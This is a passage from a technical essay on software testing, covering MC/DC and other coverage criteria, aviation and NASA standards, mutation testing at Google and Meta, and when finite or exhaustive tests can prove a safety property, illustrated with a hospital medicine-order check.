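The suite comes close to multiple-condition coverage. It covers all four combinations of C and D, and three of the four combinations of A and B. Adding 0000, an order with none of the four facts, covers the missing combination of A and B. The five tests then satisfy every criterion described so far, and all of them pass. But they don't include 1111, the urgent order from a specialist for a patient with both risks, which the program wrongly approves.

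The developer's original five tests do slightly worse. They achieve statement, branch and path coverage but not MC/DC, which also requires an urgent order from a doctor who is not a specialist and a non-urgent order from a specialist. No order of either kind can violate the safety property, so adding these tests would complete the coverage without revealing the fault.

### The same program in one line

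A programmer could write the whole check as a single decision:

```
stop = A and B and not (C and D)
```

This version gives the same result as the original for every order, including the dangerous ones, but MC/DC now requires a test of 1111. C can change the outcome by itself only when A, B and D are all "yes", so to show this the tester must compare the results for 1101 and 1111. The five tests 1111, 1101, 1110, 0101 and 1001 achieve MC/DC here.

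That test reveals the fault as long as the tester takes the expected result from the safety property and not from the code.

Hayhurst and colleagues give a smaller example of the same effect. A program can compute "(B or C) and D" in one statement, or compute "B or C" in one statement and combine the result with D in the next. Three tests achieve MC/DC for the two-statement version, but the single statement needs four. Splitting a decision can therefore make full coverage easier to reach without changing what the program does. Programmers can rarely put everything into one decision, because in most programs a result depends on decisions spread over many functions.

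### Conditions and values that coverage does not count

A coverage tool records which code ran and how each decision came out. In the original program, 0011 and 1111 produce the same record, because both make "C and D" true and end at rule 1. Full coverage requires at least one urgent order from a specialist, but the tester may choose any values for A and B, and only one of the four combinations is dangerous. A tester who picks a typical order is unlikely to choose the dangerous combination. A criterion that required every combination of the four facts across the whole program would force the tester to include it.

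Numeric thresholds cause the same difficulty inside a single condition. Hayhurst and colleagues describe software that must switch something on above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 make the condition false and true, which satisfies MC/DC, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 25,000 instead of 2,500. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 would catch that mistake, but MC/DC doesn't require them.

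The medicine-order check is faulty because the programmer left out a condition. Rule 1 should apply only if A and B do not both hold. A coverage tool cannot mark a condition as untested if it is not in the code. Similarly, according to the official guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, tests written from the code cannot reveal an entire requirement that nobody implemented.

Apple's stray line was the opposite kind of fault, one that statement coverage would have exposed. The extra jump kept every test from reaching the signature check, so any coverage report would have shown the skipped code as untested. A programmer who looked into the gap would have found the jump just above it.

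Even an accurate coverage figure of 100% applies only to the code the tool measured. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) notes that full coverage of one version of a product provides no information about code that developers left out of that version and may ship in another. Compilers also translate one line of source code into several machine instructions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests running every source statement may run 75% or fewer of the resulting machine-code statements.

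Coverage tools can be wrong. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) tried a set of small test programs on three commercial coverage tools and found anomalies in all three. They also documented long-running disputes in the aviation industry about what decision coverage and MC/DC mean, which make it hard to say whether a tool measures them correctly.

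### Mistakes that MC/DC finds and misses

In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen worked out which programming mistakes a test suite with full MC/DC would detect. They assumed that testers write the tests from a correct requirement and that the code contains a single mistake.

The tests reveal when a programmer has written "or" where the requirement has "and", and they usually reveal a wrong condition too. Suppose the requirement is "A and B" but the code has "A and C". Three tests achieve MC/DC for the requirement, and C can take eight combinations of values across them. Six of these combinations produce a wrong result in at least one test. Another leaves the code without full MC/DC, which alerts the tester. The tests miss the mistake only if C has the same value as B in all three.

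Tests can meet a coverage criterion and still miss misplaced brackets. Hayhurst and Veerhusen compare "A and (B or C)" with "(A and B) or C". Suppose a hospital program should release medicine if a doctor has signed the order (A) and either a pharmacist has checked it (B) or there is an emergency (C). With the brackets misplaced, as in the second expression, the program releases medicine in any emergency, even without a doctor's signature.

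| Doctor signed | Pharmacist checked | Emergency | Required | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | release | release |
| yes | no | no | hold | hold |
| yes | no | yes | release | release |
| no | yes | no | hold | hold |

These four tests achieve full MC/DC on both the correct and the faulty expression, and both expressions give the same result on every test. The expressions differ only for an emergency order without a doctor's signature, and none of the tests covers that case. So tests that achieve full MC/DC can miss a violation even when all the relevant conditions are in one decision.

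A similar gap exists for "or". Its three MC/DC tests are 10, 01 and 00, which never make both conditions true. If a programmer mistakenly writes an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one condition holds, the code will pass all three. If the rule was meant to stop orders for patients with either of two risks, the program would approve orders for patients with both. Hayhurst and Veerhusen recommend testing all four combinations wherever the code contains an exclusive "or".

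In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, more than 75% of respondents considered MC/DC difficult to achieve, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. But when Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson studied the software for the HETE-2 satellite, they found that the additional tests needed for MC/DC revealed important errors, and that the cost was not much higher than for weaker criteria. This is a single project, but it shows that tests added for coverage can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) emphasises that a test can still run faulty code without revealing the fault.

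### How aviation uses coverage

Aircraft developers use coverage to check their tests, not to prove that the software is safe. Their standard, DO-178C, calls for writing tests from the requirements and then measuring which code the tests run. Holloway explains in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that the required coverage depends on how critical the software is. Level D software needs no code coverage analysis. Level C needs statement coverage, Level B needs decision coverage, and Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

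MC/DC was a compromise. According to Holloway, the committee behind the standard wanted tests to explore all the logic in Level A software but thought trying every combination was impractical. It adopted MC/DC after three aircraft programmes had used a method from hardware testing.

If the tests leave some code uncovered, the developers have to find out why. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four explanations:

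- The code does something essential, but nobody wrote a requirement for it.
- A requirement exists, but nobody wrote the test.
- The software doesn't need the code.
- The code is meant for a different configuration of the system.

This process might have caught the fault in the medicine-order check. Suppose the hospital's requirements say only that the program must stop orders with both risks and approve all others. Tests based on those requirements might never include an urgent order from a specialist. Rule 1 would then remain uncovered, and someone would have to ask where it came from and whether it was safe. But if the requirements also say that urgent specialist orders should go through without delay, a test such as 0011 covers the rule, and the process no longer gives anyone a reason to question it.

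Testers could also close a coverage gap by reading the uncovered code and writing a test that runs it. The guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce rejects this practice because it can lead testers to take the expected results from the code they are testing. Any additional test should come from the requirements.

The standard also leaves decisions about what is safe to engineers who, in a separate process, analyse the whole aircraft, assign the software its level and write the safety requirements. Holloway agrees with critics that DO-178C is, strictly speaking, not a safety standard. It assumes that the requirements already include everything necessary for safety, so software that meets them is safe enough. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, that if the requirements omit a hazard, developers who follow the standard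 may correctly implement bad requirements. In their reconstruction of the standard's reasoning, everything that Level A adds to Level B, including MC/DC, is meant to increase confidence in the evidence.

Aviation's safety record supports the approach as a whole. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, wrote that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous edition of the standard appeared in 1992. This excludes accidents in which software correctly followed a bad requirement. The record also can't be attributed to coverage alone, because the same projects also had to follow the standard's rules on requirements, reviews and independent checks.

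### NASA's 100% rule

NASA requires full MC/DC for all safety-critical software components, including those in small projects. NASA's *SWE-219*, which explains the rule, says that a technical authority must review and approve any exception. For example, engineers may be unable to reach full MC/DC on a commercial operating system such as VxWorks, and often rely on the supplier's certification and testing instead.

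The explanation overstates what MC/DC guarantees. It says that 100% coverage ensures there are no "blind spots" in critical software, but the medicine-order check still has one after four tests that achieve full MC/DC. In the handbook's example, an emergency brake must engage when a sensor reading exceeds a threshold and an override switch is off. Three tests achieve MC/DC on that decision, but if their readings are far from the threshold, they would pass even if the threshold were wrong. The page on coverage measurements does include the caveat that coverage does not mean the code has been tested in every situation.

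The rule is still useful because it forces a team to examine every condition in its safety-critical decisions, and the need for approval makes untested code harder to ignore. A companion rule from NASA deals with code that is hard to test because it has too many paths. It requires developers to assess any safety-critical component whose cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, is above 15.

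### Replacing some tests with proof

RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, sets the conditions under which aviation software developers can replace some tests with formal verification. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical argument that a program satisfies a stated property on every input the argument covers.

Moy and Ledinot describe how Airbus uses proof in place of unit tests for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes logical formulas that state what a function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. Once an engineer has written the function in C, a proof tool tries to show that the code always meets the guarantee when the assumptions hold. Airbus found that this took less effort overall than unit testing, especially when engineers later changed the software.

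Code coverage does not apply to a proof, because a proof does not run the program. DO-333 replaces it with four checks. Developers must show that they have verified every requirement and justified every assumption, that the requirements specify a result for all inputs, that no output depends on an input it should not, and that the program contains no code without a purpose. The third check could expose the fault in the medicine-order program. The safety property requires the program to stop an order with both risks regardless of who placed it or how urgent it is, but the program's result depends on C and D.

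A proof establishes only the property the engineer chooses. An engineer could prove that the program follows its three rules but not that it meets the hospital's safety property, because 1111 violates that property. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. Airbus still tests how proved functions work together, including their timing and their behaviour on the actual hardware.

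## Whether tests that run faulty code would notice the fault

A test that uses an urgent order from a specialist for a patient with neither risk runs the faulty rule 1 of the medicine-order check but still passes. Code coverage does not measure whether any test would fail if the code it runs were wrong. Checked coverage and mutation testing are attempts to measure this.

### From a fault to a failing test

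A fault makes a test fail only if four things happen in turn. Baral and Offutt, in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, trace the first three to research from the 1980s. Later work added the fourth because automated tests often check only part of a program's output.

1. Reach: the test runs the faulty code.
2. Infect: the faulty code makes the program's internal state wrong.
3. Propagate: the wrong state leads to a wrong output.
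4. Reveal: an assertion looks at the wrong part of the output and rejects it.

The order 0011 (the values of A, B, C and D) reaches rule 1 but does not put the program in a wrong state. The order 1111 reaches the rule and makes the program choose approval when it should refuse, and that choice reaches the output. An assertion that the output is "stop" then reveals the fault.

Baral and Offutt studied 137 tests that teams of students wrote for a program that lists the dates on which a class can retake its quizzes. The program had five known faults, and the researchers put each into a separate version. They ran every test twice, once with the students' assertions and once with an oracle that checked everything the program printed. They repeated the study with a simpler calendar program and with professionals.

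| | Students, quiz program | Students, calendar | Professionals, quiz program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 137 | 184 | 14 |
| Pairs of test and fault | 685 | 920 | 70 |
| Reached the fault | 397 | 627 | 60 |
| Infected the state | 27 | 164 | 14 |
| Propagated to the output | 27 | 163 | 14 |
| Revealed by an assertion | 8 | 116 | 1 |

In the students' tests of the quiz program, 370 of the 397 pairs that reached a fault left the program's state correct. Four of the five faults concerned weeks without classes, so a test with ordinary dates ran the faulty code without corrupting the state, and better assertions would not have helped. The assertions missed the error in 19 of the 27 pairs that produced a wrong output.

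Some testers copied the expected output from the faulty program, including a calendar in which August has 30 days. One wrote no assertions. The professionals did worst, but they wrote only 14 tests, too few to conclude much about professionals in general.

### Checked coverage

In *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2011) proposed a stricter measure that counts a statement only if it influences a value that an assertion examines. Their tool records a test run and works backwards from each assertion, collecting every statement that supplied a value the assertion depends on and every condition that decided whether such a statement would run. The result is a dynamic slice, and checked coverage is the percentage of the program's statements that appear in at least one slice. Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers and also counts its calls. If the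 test checks only the returned number, the line that updates the count is covered but not checked.

One test in the Java library Jaxen passes a series of expressions to a parser and never checks the results. It runs 83% of the parser's statements, but its checked coverage, the share of statements that contribute to a checked result, is 0%. Adding an assertion that the result is not null raises checked coverage to 65%, although this assertion would pass for almost any wrong result. Across seven projects, Schuler and Zeller found average statement coverage of 67% and average checked coverage of 43%. Some of the difference arose because the tool could not track values through code that manipulates memory directly.

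A test without assertions can still fail if the program crashes, but it won't fail when the medicine-order check approves a dangerous order, because that doesn't crash anything. In the SE Radio interview *Goran Petrovic on Mutation Testing at Google* (2024), Petrović goes slightly too far when he says that a test that calls a function without any assertion can give full coverage and never catch a real bug.

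The four tests of the medicine-order check have full checked coverage if each asserts the exact result, because every statement in the program then influences an answer that some assertion compares with "approve" or "stop". Checked coverage can expose missing assertions, but the problem here is that no test includes the dangerous order.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing changes the program slightly and reruns the tests to see whether any of them fails. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives the example of replacing "x equals y" with "x does not equal y". Testers call each altered copy a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered one, and a mutant that no test kills stays live. The mutation score is

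$$\frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

An equivalent mutant gives the same result as the original on every input, so no test can kill it. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, describe a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when the count equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" doesn't affect when the loop stops. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person often has to decide whether a surviving mutant is equivalent or the tests are too weak.

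Here are five mutants of the medicine-order check, with the results of the developer's five original tests and the four tests that achieve MC/DC.

| Change to the program | Orders whose result changes | Five original tests | Four MC/DC tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 returns "stop" | 0011, 0111, 1011, 1111 | killed | killed |
| Rule 1 uses "C or D" | 1101, 1110 | live | killed |
| Rule 2 uses "A or B" | 0100, 0101, 0110, 1000, 1001, 1010 | killed | killed |
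| Delete rule 2 | 1100, 1101, 1110 | killed | killed |
| Delete rule 1 | 1111 | live | live |

Rule 1 changes the outcome only for 1111, so a tester can kill the mutant that deletes it only with a violating input.

The new test exposes the fault only if the tester takes the expected answer, "stop", from the safety property. But in mutation testing, testers usually assume the existing program is correct and write a test that passes on it. A tester who does this writes "approve" as the expected answer, and the resulting test kills the mutant and raises the MC/DC suite's score to 100%.

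Mutation testing might not lead the tester to the dangerous order if rule 1 also had a legitimate effect. Suppose the program also stopped unusually large orders, and rule 1 rightly let urgent specialist orders through despite their size. A test with a large urgent order from a specialist for a patient with neither risk would then kill the mutant that deletes rule 1, because the correct program approves that order and the mutant stops it. The tester would have no further reason to try 1111.

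Mutation testing can fail to reveal that a rule is missing. Suppose the medicine is also dangerous in pregnancy, and one of the order's other 16 facts records whether the patient is pregnant, but the program never reads that fact. Mutants made by changing or deleting existing code don't read it either, so a test suite can kill all of them without including a pregnant patient.

### Forced branches in eleven Java projects

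*Covered Is Not Checked* presents Veritas, a tool that applies one kind of mutation to every decision in a program. For each outcome that the tests cover, Veritas forces the decision to go the other way and reruns the tests that reached it. If the program takes a different path and a test that used to pass now fails, the outcome counts as checked.

Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain tried Veritas on eleven open-source Java projects, whose own tests covered 32,944 of 51,382 branch outcomes. Veritas could change 18.2% of the covered outcomes without making any test fail. Another 2% gave no clear answer, often because the forced change kept a loop from ending. Even among methods whose outcomes were all covered, a third contained at least one that could change unnoticed. In one method, which describes a command-line option in words, the tests covered all eight outcomes but would have missed a change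 to seven, because they checked only that the description existed and began with the right few characters.

In the medicine-order check, forcing "C and D" to be false has the same effect as deleting rule 1. The test 0011 then passes through rules 2 and 3 and still ends in "approve". Veritas would report the outcome as covered but unnoticed.

The researchers examined 22 unnoticed outcomes, two from each project, to see why the tests had missed the change. In 11, the change made no difference to the result for the inputs the tests used, so the tests needed a new input, as they do for the medicine. In eight, the change affected something that didn't matter to the result, such as a shortcut that only saves time. In two, the change had a visible effect that the tests didn't check, and one was a measurement error. The sample is small, but it suggests that 18.2% overstates the share of real weaknesses,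 and that stronger assertions would fix only a few of them.

In ordinary mutation testing on the same projects, 12,822 mutants survived even though tests reached them. Of these, 53.2% never changed the path of any test, because every existing input already produced the outcome the mutant forced, so adding assertions to those tests wouldn't help. Another 46.6% did change the path, but every test still passed. A standard report labels both kinds "survived", so a developer can't tell from it whether the tests need a new input or a new assertion.

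Veritas also showed that an outcome can influence an assertion without the tests detecting a change in it. On six projects where the researchers could compare the two methods, 19% of the outcomes that slicing counted as checked could change without any test failing. For example, one function checks whether its input is empty and then calls another function that repeats the check, so skipping the first check changes the path but not the output. Slicing also missed many outcomes whose change did make a test fail, partly because of limits in the slicing tool.

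### Coverage and fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied whether tests find more faults when developers raise coverage. They took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code, and made 31,000 test suites from random subsets of the tests their developers had written, with 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. For each suite they measured coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

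When suites of all sizes were compared together, those with higher coverage usually killed more mutants. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.85, where 1 means that coverage and kills rank the suites identically. Among suites of the same size, it fell to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the correlation between coverage and the total share of mutants killed fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and type of coverage. Overall, the correlation was low to moderate once size was fixed, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted kills no better than statement coverage.

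Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage can help identify untested code but is a poor target. They also suggested that the aviation standard's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality, but their data give little support for this. They measured a criterion even stricter than MC/DC, and the complete test suites of the five programs reached only 9% to 70% of it. Aircraft developers have to reach 100% MC/DC with tests written from requirements, and the study included no test suites like that.

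Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to holding suite size fixed at all. Developers write tests to exercise features or cover code, not to reach a set number of tests, and the suite grows as a result. Size and coverage therefore rise together, so holding size fixed removes much of the variation in coverage. This weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection, even if aiming for coverage is what made the suite good.

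They add a statistical objection to studies that ask whether each suite detects one particular real fault. The answer is yes or no, while coverage or a mutation score can take many values, and the ordinary correlation between two such quantities can't reach 1. If a share p of the suites detects the fault and the scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max}=\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}$$

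where z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability p. The ceiling is 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, 0.58 when a tenth do, and 0.27 when one in a hundred does. A study of a fault that few suites detect will thus find a weak correlation however good the measure is. This second objection doesn't touch Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants killed and used a different correlation, but the first does.

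Chen and colleagues compared coverage and mutation as ways of choosing tests, using 231 real faults from Java projects. They built suites from the developers' tests one test at a time, adding a test only if it covered new code under one method or killed a new mutant under the other, and compared each suite with a random one of the same size. Both methods beat random choice. Coverage did at least as well as mutation until no test could add more coverage, and switching to mutation at that point gave the best results. When the researchers instead shrank complete suites, those that still killed every mutant mostly kept their ability to detect the fault, while those that kept only their coverage lost much of it.

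Together the two studies support using coverage to decide what to test next, but not treating a high percentage as proof that the tests are good. A smaller study by Kochhar, Thung and Lo (2015), *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness*, is consistent with this. Using 67 real bugs from one Java system and 92 from another, they found moderate and strong correlations between coverage and bug detection, though they did not control for test suite size. They generated the tests from the repaired versions, so every test had the right expected result, an advantage that a tester with only the faulty program lacks.

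### Artificial faults and rare real ones

Most of this evidence comes from mutants, and studies of mutants can leave out the faults that are hardest to find. Inozemtseva and Holmes had too many live mutants to inspect by hand, so they treated every mutant that a program's complete test suite missed as equivalent. In Apache POI, this removed 9,630 of 27,565 mutants, or 35%. Some really were equivalent, but others must have changed the program's behaviour only on inputs that no developer had tried. The same method would have excluded the mutant that deletes rule 1, because the developer's five tests miss it.

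The mutation score also gives a mutant that almost any test would kill the same weight as one that only a single unusual order would kill. The four MC/DC tests miss the mutant that matters but still score 80%, because they kill the other four in the table.

Collections of real faults are also biased, because they omit faults that nobody has discovered. Every fault that Chen and colleagues studied had at least one test that detected it. Even so, many were hard to detect. They also analysed larger pools that combined the developers' tests with generated ones, and for 30% of the faults, only one test in the pool detected the fault. A random half of the pool has a 50% chance of missing such a fault. Another fault was detected by 23 of 6,068 tests, so a random tenth of the pool would detect it about 91% of the time.

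Inozemtseva and Holmes cite several studies in which test suites that killed more mutants also detected more real faults. A high mutation score is therefore good evidence that a suite would detect common kinds of mistake. It is much weaker evidence that the suite would detect violations that occur only with an unusual combination of inputs, because few of the mutants in a typical study, and few of the known bugs, are of that kind.

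### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Mutation testing takes a lot of computation because each mutant requires a fresh run of the tests. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* describes how Google, which has two billion lines of code and runs more than 150 million tests a day, limits this work. Google's tool mutates only the lines a programmer is changing and shows the mutants that the tests fail to catch during code review, when a colleague reads the change before it takes effect. The aim is to show developers a few mutants worth acting on, as Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2023) explain in *Please fix this mutant*.

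Such a tool would suit the medicine-order check. When the programmer submitted rule 1, the tool could show the reviewer that deleting the rule makes no test fail, and the reviewer could ask what it was for. But the tool creates no mutants of code written before the company adopted it until somebody edits that code.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta targets mutants at a specific concern, in this case privacy. A language model reads a description of an earlier privacy bug and plants similar bugs in other parts of the code. The system keeps those that the existing tests miss and generates new tests to catch them. Applied to 10,795 classes (units of code in the company's Android apps), it produced 571 new tests. Of these, 277 covered no new lines, so a tool that accepted only tests that add coverage would have rejected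 them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

All 571 tests had to pass on the current code, so they guard against future mistakes but can't reveal a violation that is already there. In the medicine-order check, a system like this could find 1111 and produce a test that expects "approve".

A later Meta system, described in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tries to generate tests that pass on the code before a proposed change and fail after it. In the more successful version, a language model infers the change's purpose, lists ways it could go wrong, and builds mutants from that list to guide the tests. This version found at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes it generated tests for, compared with 1.6% for mutation-guided tests written without access to the change.

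A test may fail only because the programmer changed the program's behaviour on purpose. The researchers therefore sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the new behaviour was intended. Eight of the messages revealed confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so the bugs found were worth the effort.

If the hospital's program had started with only rules 2 and 3, this method could have caught rule 1 when it was added, because the program stops 1111 before the change and approves it afterwards. The engineer would then have to decide which result is right. The method could not have caught rule 1 if it had been there from the start, because there would be no earlier version to compare against.

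### Checks that pass without running

An assertion can't reveal a fault if it never runs, as in the rotten green tests in Java projects. The same can happen to a set of checks. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes software that searches stored sensor readings for specified conditions. Before each release, an automatic gate ran a set of checks on the software and blocked the release if any failed. For about two weeks, the gate reported PASS even though some of the checks had not run.

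Two of the checks were meant to confirm that the software raised no false alarms. Both needed a database that nobody had set up in the test environment, so both ended in an error, and the gate recorded them as unavailable. The gate counted failures only among checks that had produced a result. Neither of these had, so it found no failures and that part of the gate passed. Another part passed after running six of its eight checks. The whole run took 48 seconds, which looked healthy but was partly due to the skipped work.

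The rule "no check failed" is true even when no check runs. Jeon fixed this by comparing the number of checks that had run with the number defined, and by adding a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The gate then immediately failed on the same six out of eight. Jeon also wrote eleven tests for the new rule, six of which failed on the old one. Jeon concluded that any such gate should be tried on a case where every check breaks down, because a case where everything works will never expose this fault.

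Outsiders can't inspect the system because Jeon kept it anonymous, but they can reproduce the mechanism in a few lines of code. The repaired gate still didn't measure how well a check worked once it ran. Jeon later found a detector that was triggering by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, which the gate would have shown as an ordinary pass.

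## When a finite set of tests proves a safety property

A hospital could determine whether its medicine-order check is safe by testing it on all 1,048,576 possible orders. This is an exception to Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence, and his own argument helps identify such exceptions.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, asked how anyone could know that a computer's multiplication circuit works. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit numbers, which gives 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all had to be right. A sample of tests could miss whole classes of critical cases.

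The argument has three premises:

1. The claim covers every permitted input.
2. A test shows the result for one input.
3. Nothing connects the results on tested inputs with the results on untested ones.

If all three hold, passing tests cannot prove the claim until every input has been tested. But Dijkstra applied this argument only to a "black box", a mechanism whose inner workings the tester ignores. In another essay, *On the reliability of programs*, he accepted that someone who studies the internal structure may conclude that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well".

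Let T be the set of tested inputs, and let ok(x) mean that the program's result on input x is acceptable. The missing connection is then

$$\big(\forall x\in T:\ \mathrm{ok}(x)\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\big(\forall x:\ \mathrm{ok}(x)\big)$$

Call this the linking assumption. If it is true and every test in T passes, the program is safe on every input.

### Running every input

A complete run tests every input, so it requires no assumption linking tested inputs to untested ones. At a millisecond per order, running every possible medicine order takes about 17 minutes and finds all 65,536 violations. If the hospital then repairs the program and a second complete run finds no violations, the safety property holds.

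When only one order violates the property, a complete run is also more efficient than random testing, because random testing repeats some orders. After 1,048,576 random draws, about 37% of the possible orders remain untested.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, measured how fast exhaustive tests could run on a control algorithm already in service. Each processor core ran 320 tests a second, and the test oracle, an executable specification, took up most of that time. Without the oracle, a core ran about a million cases a second. Ashmore concluded that a 32-core computer could exhaustively test software with three 8-bit numbers and three yes/no values as inputs within 24 hours. That is 2²⁷, or about 134 million, cases, which would take under four hours at 320 tests a second per core.

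Ashmore also proposed "partial exhaustive" testing for software that must take a safe action under certain conditions. If only a few million inputs meet those conditions, a tester can run all of them and skip the rest. In the medicine example, the safety property concerns only patients with both risks, so 262,144 orders are enough. Those tests don't check whether the program also stops orders it should approve, and Ashmore notes that a safety argument has to cover unnecessary safe actions too.

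Faster computers have made it feasible to test Dijkstra's example exhaustively. At a million multiplications a second per core, a 32-core computer would take about 18 years to do all 2⁵⁴ multiplications, not counting the time to check the answers, and a thousand such computers would take about a week. But each extra bit of input doubles the work. Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers would take 2¹²⁸ multiplications, which no collection of computers could finish.

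A tester can sometimes reduce the number of inputs to check by narrowing the claim. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* suggests checking a date function for every date within 10,000 years of today. For security, it cautions that if an input outside that range corrupts the computer's memory, that is still a bug, even if ordinary users never enter it.

For a complete run to prove a safety property, the oracle must also be right, the test computer must behave like the one in use, and the inputs must include any stored state that affects the result. Daniels and Tudor's program with the run counter would pass a test of every external input but fail later, when the counter returned to zero.

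### Polynomials and random points

Suppose a program should return x² but returns 3x − 2. Tests at x = 1 and x = 2 pass, but a test at any other number fails, because the two formulas differ by (x − 1)(x − 2), which is zero only at 1 and 2.

The same reasoning works for any polynomial, a sum of powers of x with constant multipliers. A polynomial whose highest power is d has degree d, and it is zero at no more than d points unless it is zero everywhere. Suppose the program's output and the required output are both polynomials of degree at most d. Their difference also has degree at most d, so if they agree at d + 1 points, the difference is zero everywhere. When d is 2, three passing tests on different inputs therefore prove that the program is right on infinitely many inputs.

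With n variables, a tester who wants certainty may need as many as (d + 1)ⁿ points. Random points need far fewer. Choose a value for each variable at random from a finite set S containing |S| numbers. If a polynomial P of total degree d is not zero everywhere, then

$$\Pr[P(r_1,\dots,r_n)=0]\;\le\;\frac{d}{|S|}$$

To prove this, write P as a polynomial in the first variable, with coefficients that are polynomials in the others. Let i be the highest power of the first variable that appears. The coefficient of that power has degree at most d − i, so by the same result for fewer variables, random values make it zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If it isn't zero, P becomes a polynomial of degree i in one variable. That polynomial has at most i zeros, so a random value is one of them with probability at most i/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

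Proving that two polynomials of degree 10 in five variables are identical could take 11⁵ = 161,051 tests. One test with values chosen at random from a set of a million numbers would miss a difference with probability at most 1 in 100,000, and two independent tests would both miss it with probability at most 1 in 10 billion.

Lipton (2009) recalls in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* that he and Richard DeMillo published a version of this result in 1978 for people who test programs. They left out a formal lemma because they thought it would put software engineers off. Richard Zippel and Jack Schwartz published their versions in 1979 and 1980, and the result usually carries only their names. Lipton credits Schwartz with the bound d/|S| and describes the 1978 bound as the weaker dn/|S|, though a reader objected in a comment that the usual formula appears nowhere in Schwartz's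 paper. The result itself is not in doubt, and Kim and Tan's *The Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2023) gives a formal version that a computer can check.

Random testing is powerful for programs that compute polynomials of low degree. If such a program is wrong anywhere, it is wrong almost everywhere, so violations can't be rare and passing one random test is strong evidence that the program is correct. Most programs don't have this property. For example, a program that returns x² except when x is 77,000 does not compute a polynomial of low degree, and a random test would almost certainly miss the exception.

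Computer arithmetic can also break the assumption. The bound holds in a number system where one can divide by anything except zero. Ordinary 32-bit integers wrap around to zero after 2³² − 1, so 2³¹ × x is zero for every even x. A program whose answer was wrong by 2³¹ × x would pass a random test half the time, even though the error is a polynomial of degree 1.

The bound doesn't help with the medicine-order check. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the product A × B × C × D is 1 for a violating order and 0 for every other order. It has degree 4 and each fact has only two possible values, so the bound on the chance of a miss is 4/2 = 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Zippel's version, which another comment on Lipton's post quotes, is more informative here. If no variable has a power above d, a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at a share of at least (1 − d/|S|)ⁿ of the points.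 For four yes/no facts, that share is 1 in 16, the true violation rate among all possible orders. A tester who doesn't know which of the 20 facts matter has to set n = 20, and the guaranteed share falls to 1 in 1,048,576.

### One test for each class

Suppose the hospital also requires the program to stop every order for a patient aged 65 or over. A tester enters orders for patients aged 40 and 70, and the program approves the first and stops the second. Geller (1976), in *Test Data as an Aid in Proving Program Correctness*, proved when these two tests are enough. The program and the requirement must both depend only on the same yes/no questions, in this case whether the patient is at least 65. The answers divide the inputs into classes, and one passing test from each class proves that the program meets the requirement for every input.

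A programmer who types "over 65" instead of "65 or over" breaks this condition, because the program now makes a different comparison. The tests at 40 and 70 still pass, but the program approves orders for patients who are exactly 65.

Tests at 64 and 65 would catch the mistake, and they rely on a weaker assumption, that the program switches from "approve" to "stop" at a single age. If it approves at 64 and stops at 65, the switch must happen at 65. Even this assumption can fail, since a program that stores birth years as two digits might treat a 105-year-old patient as a five-year-old.

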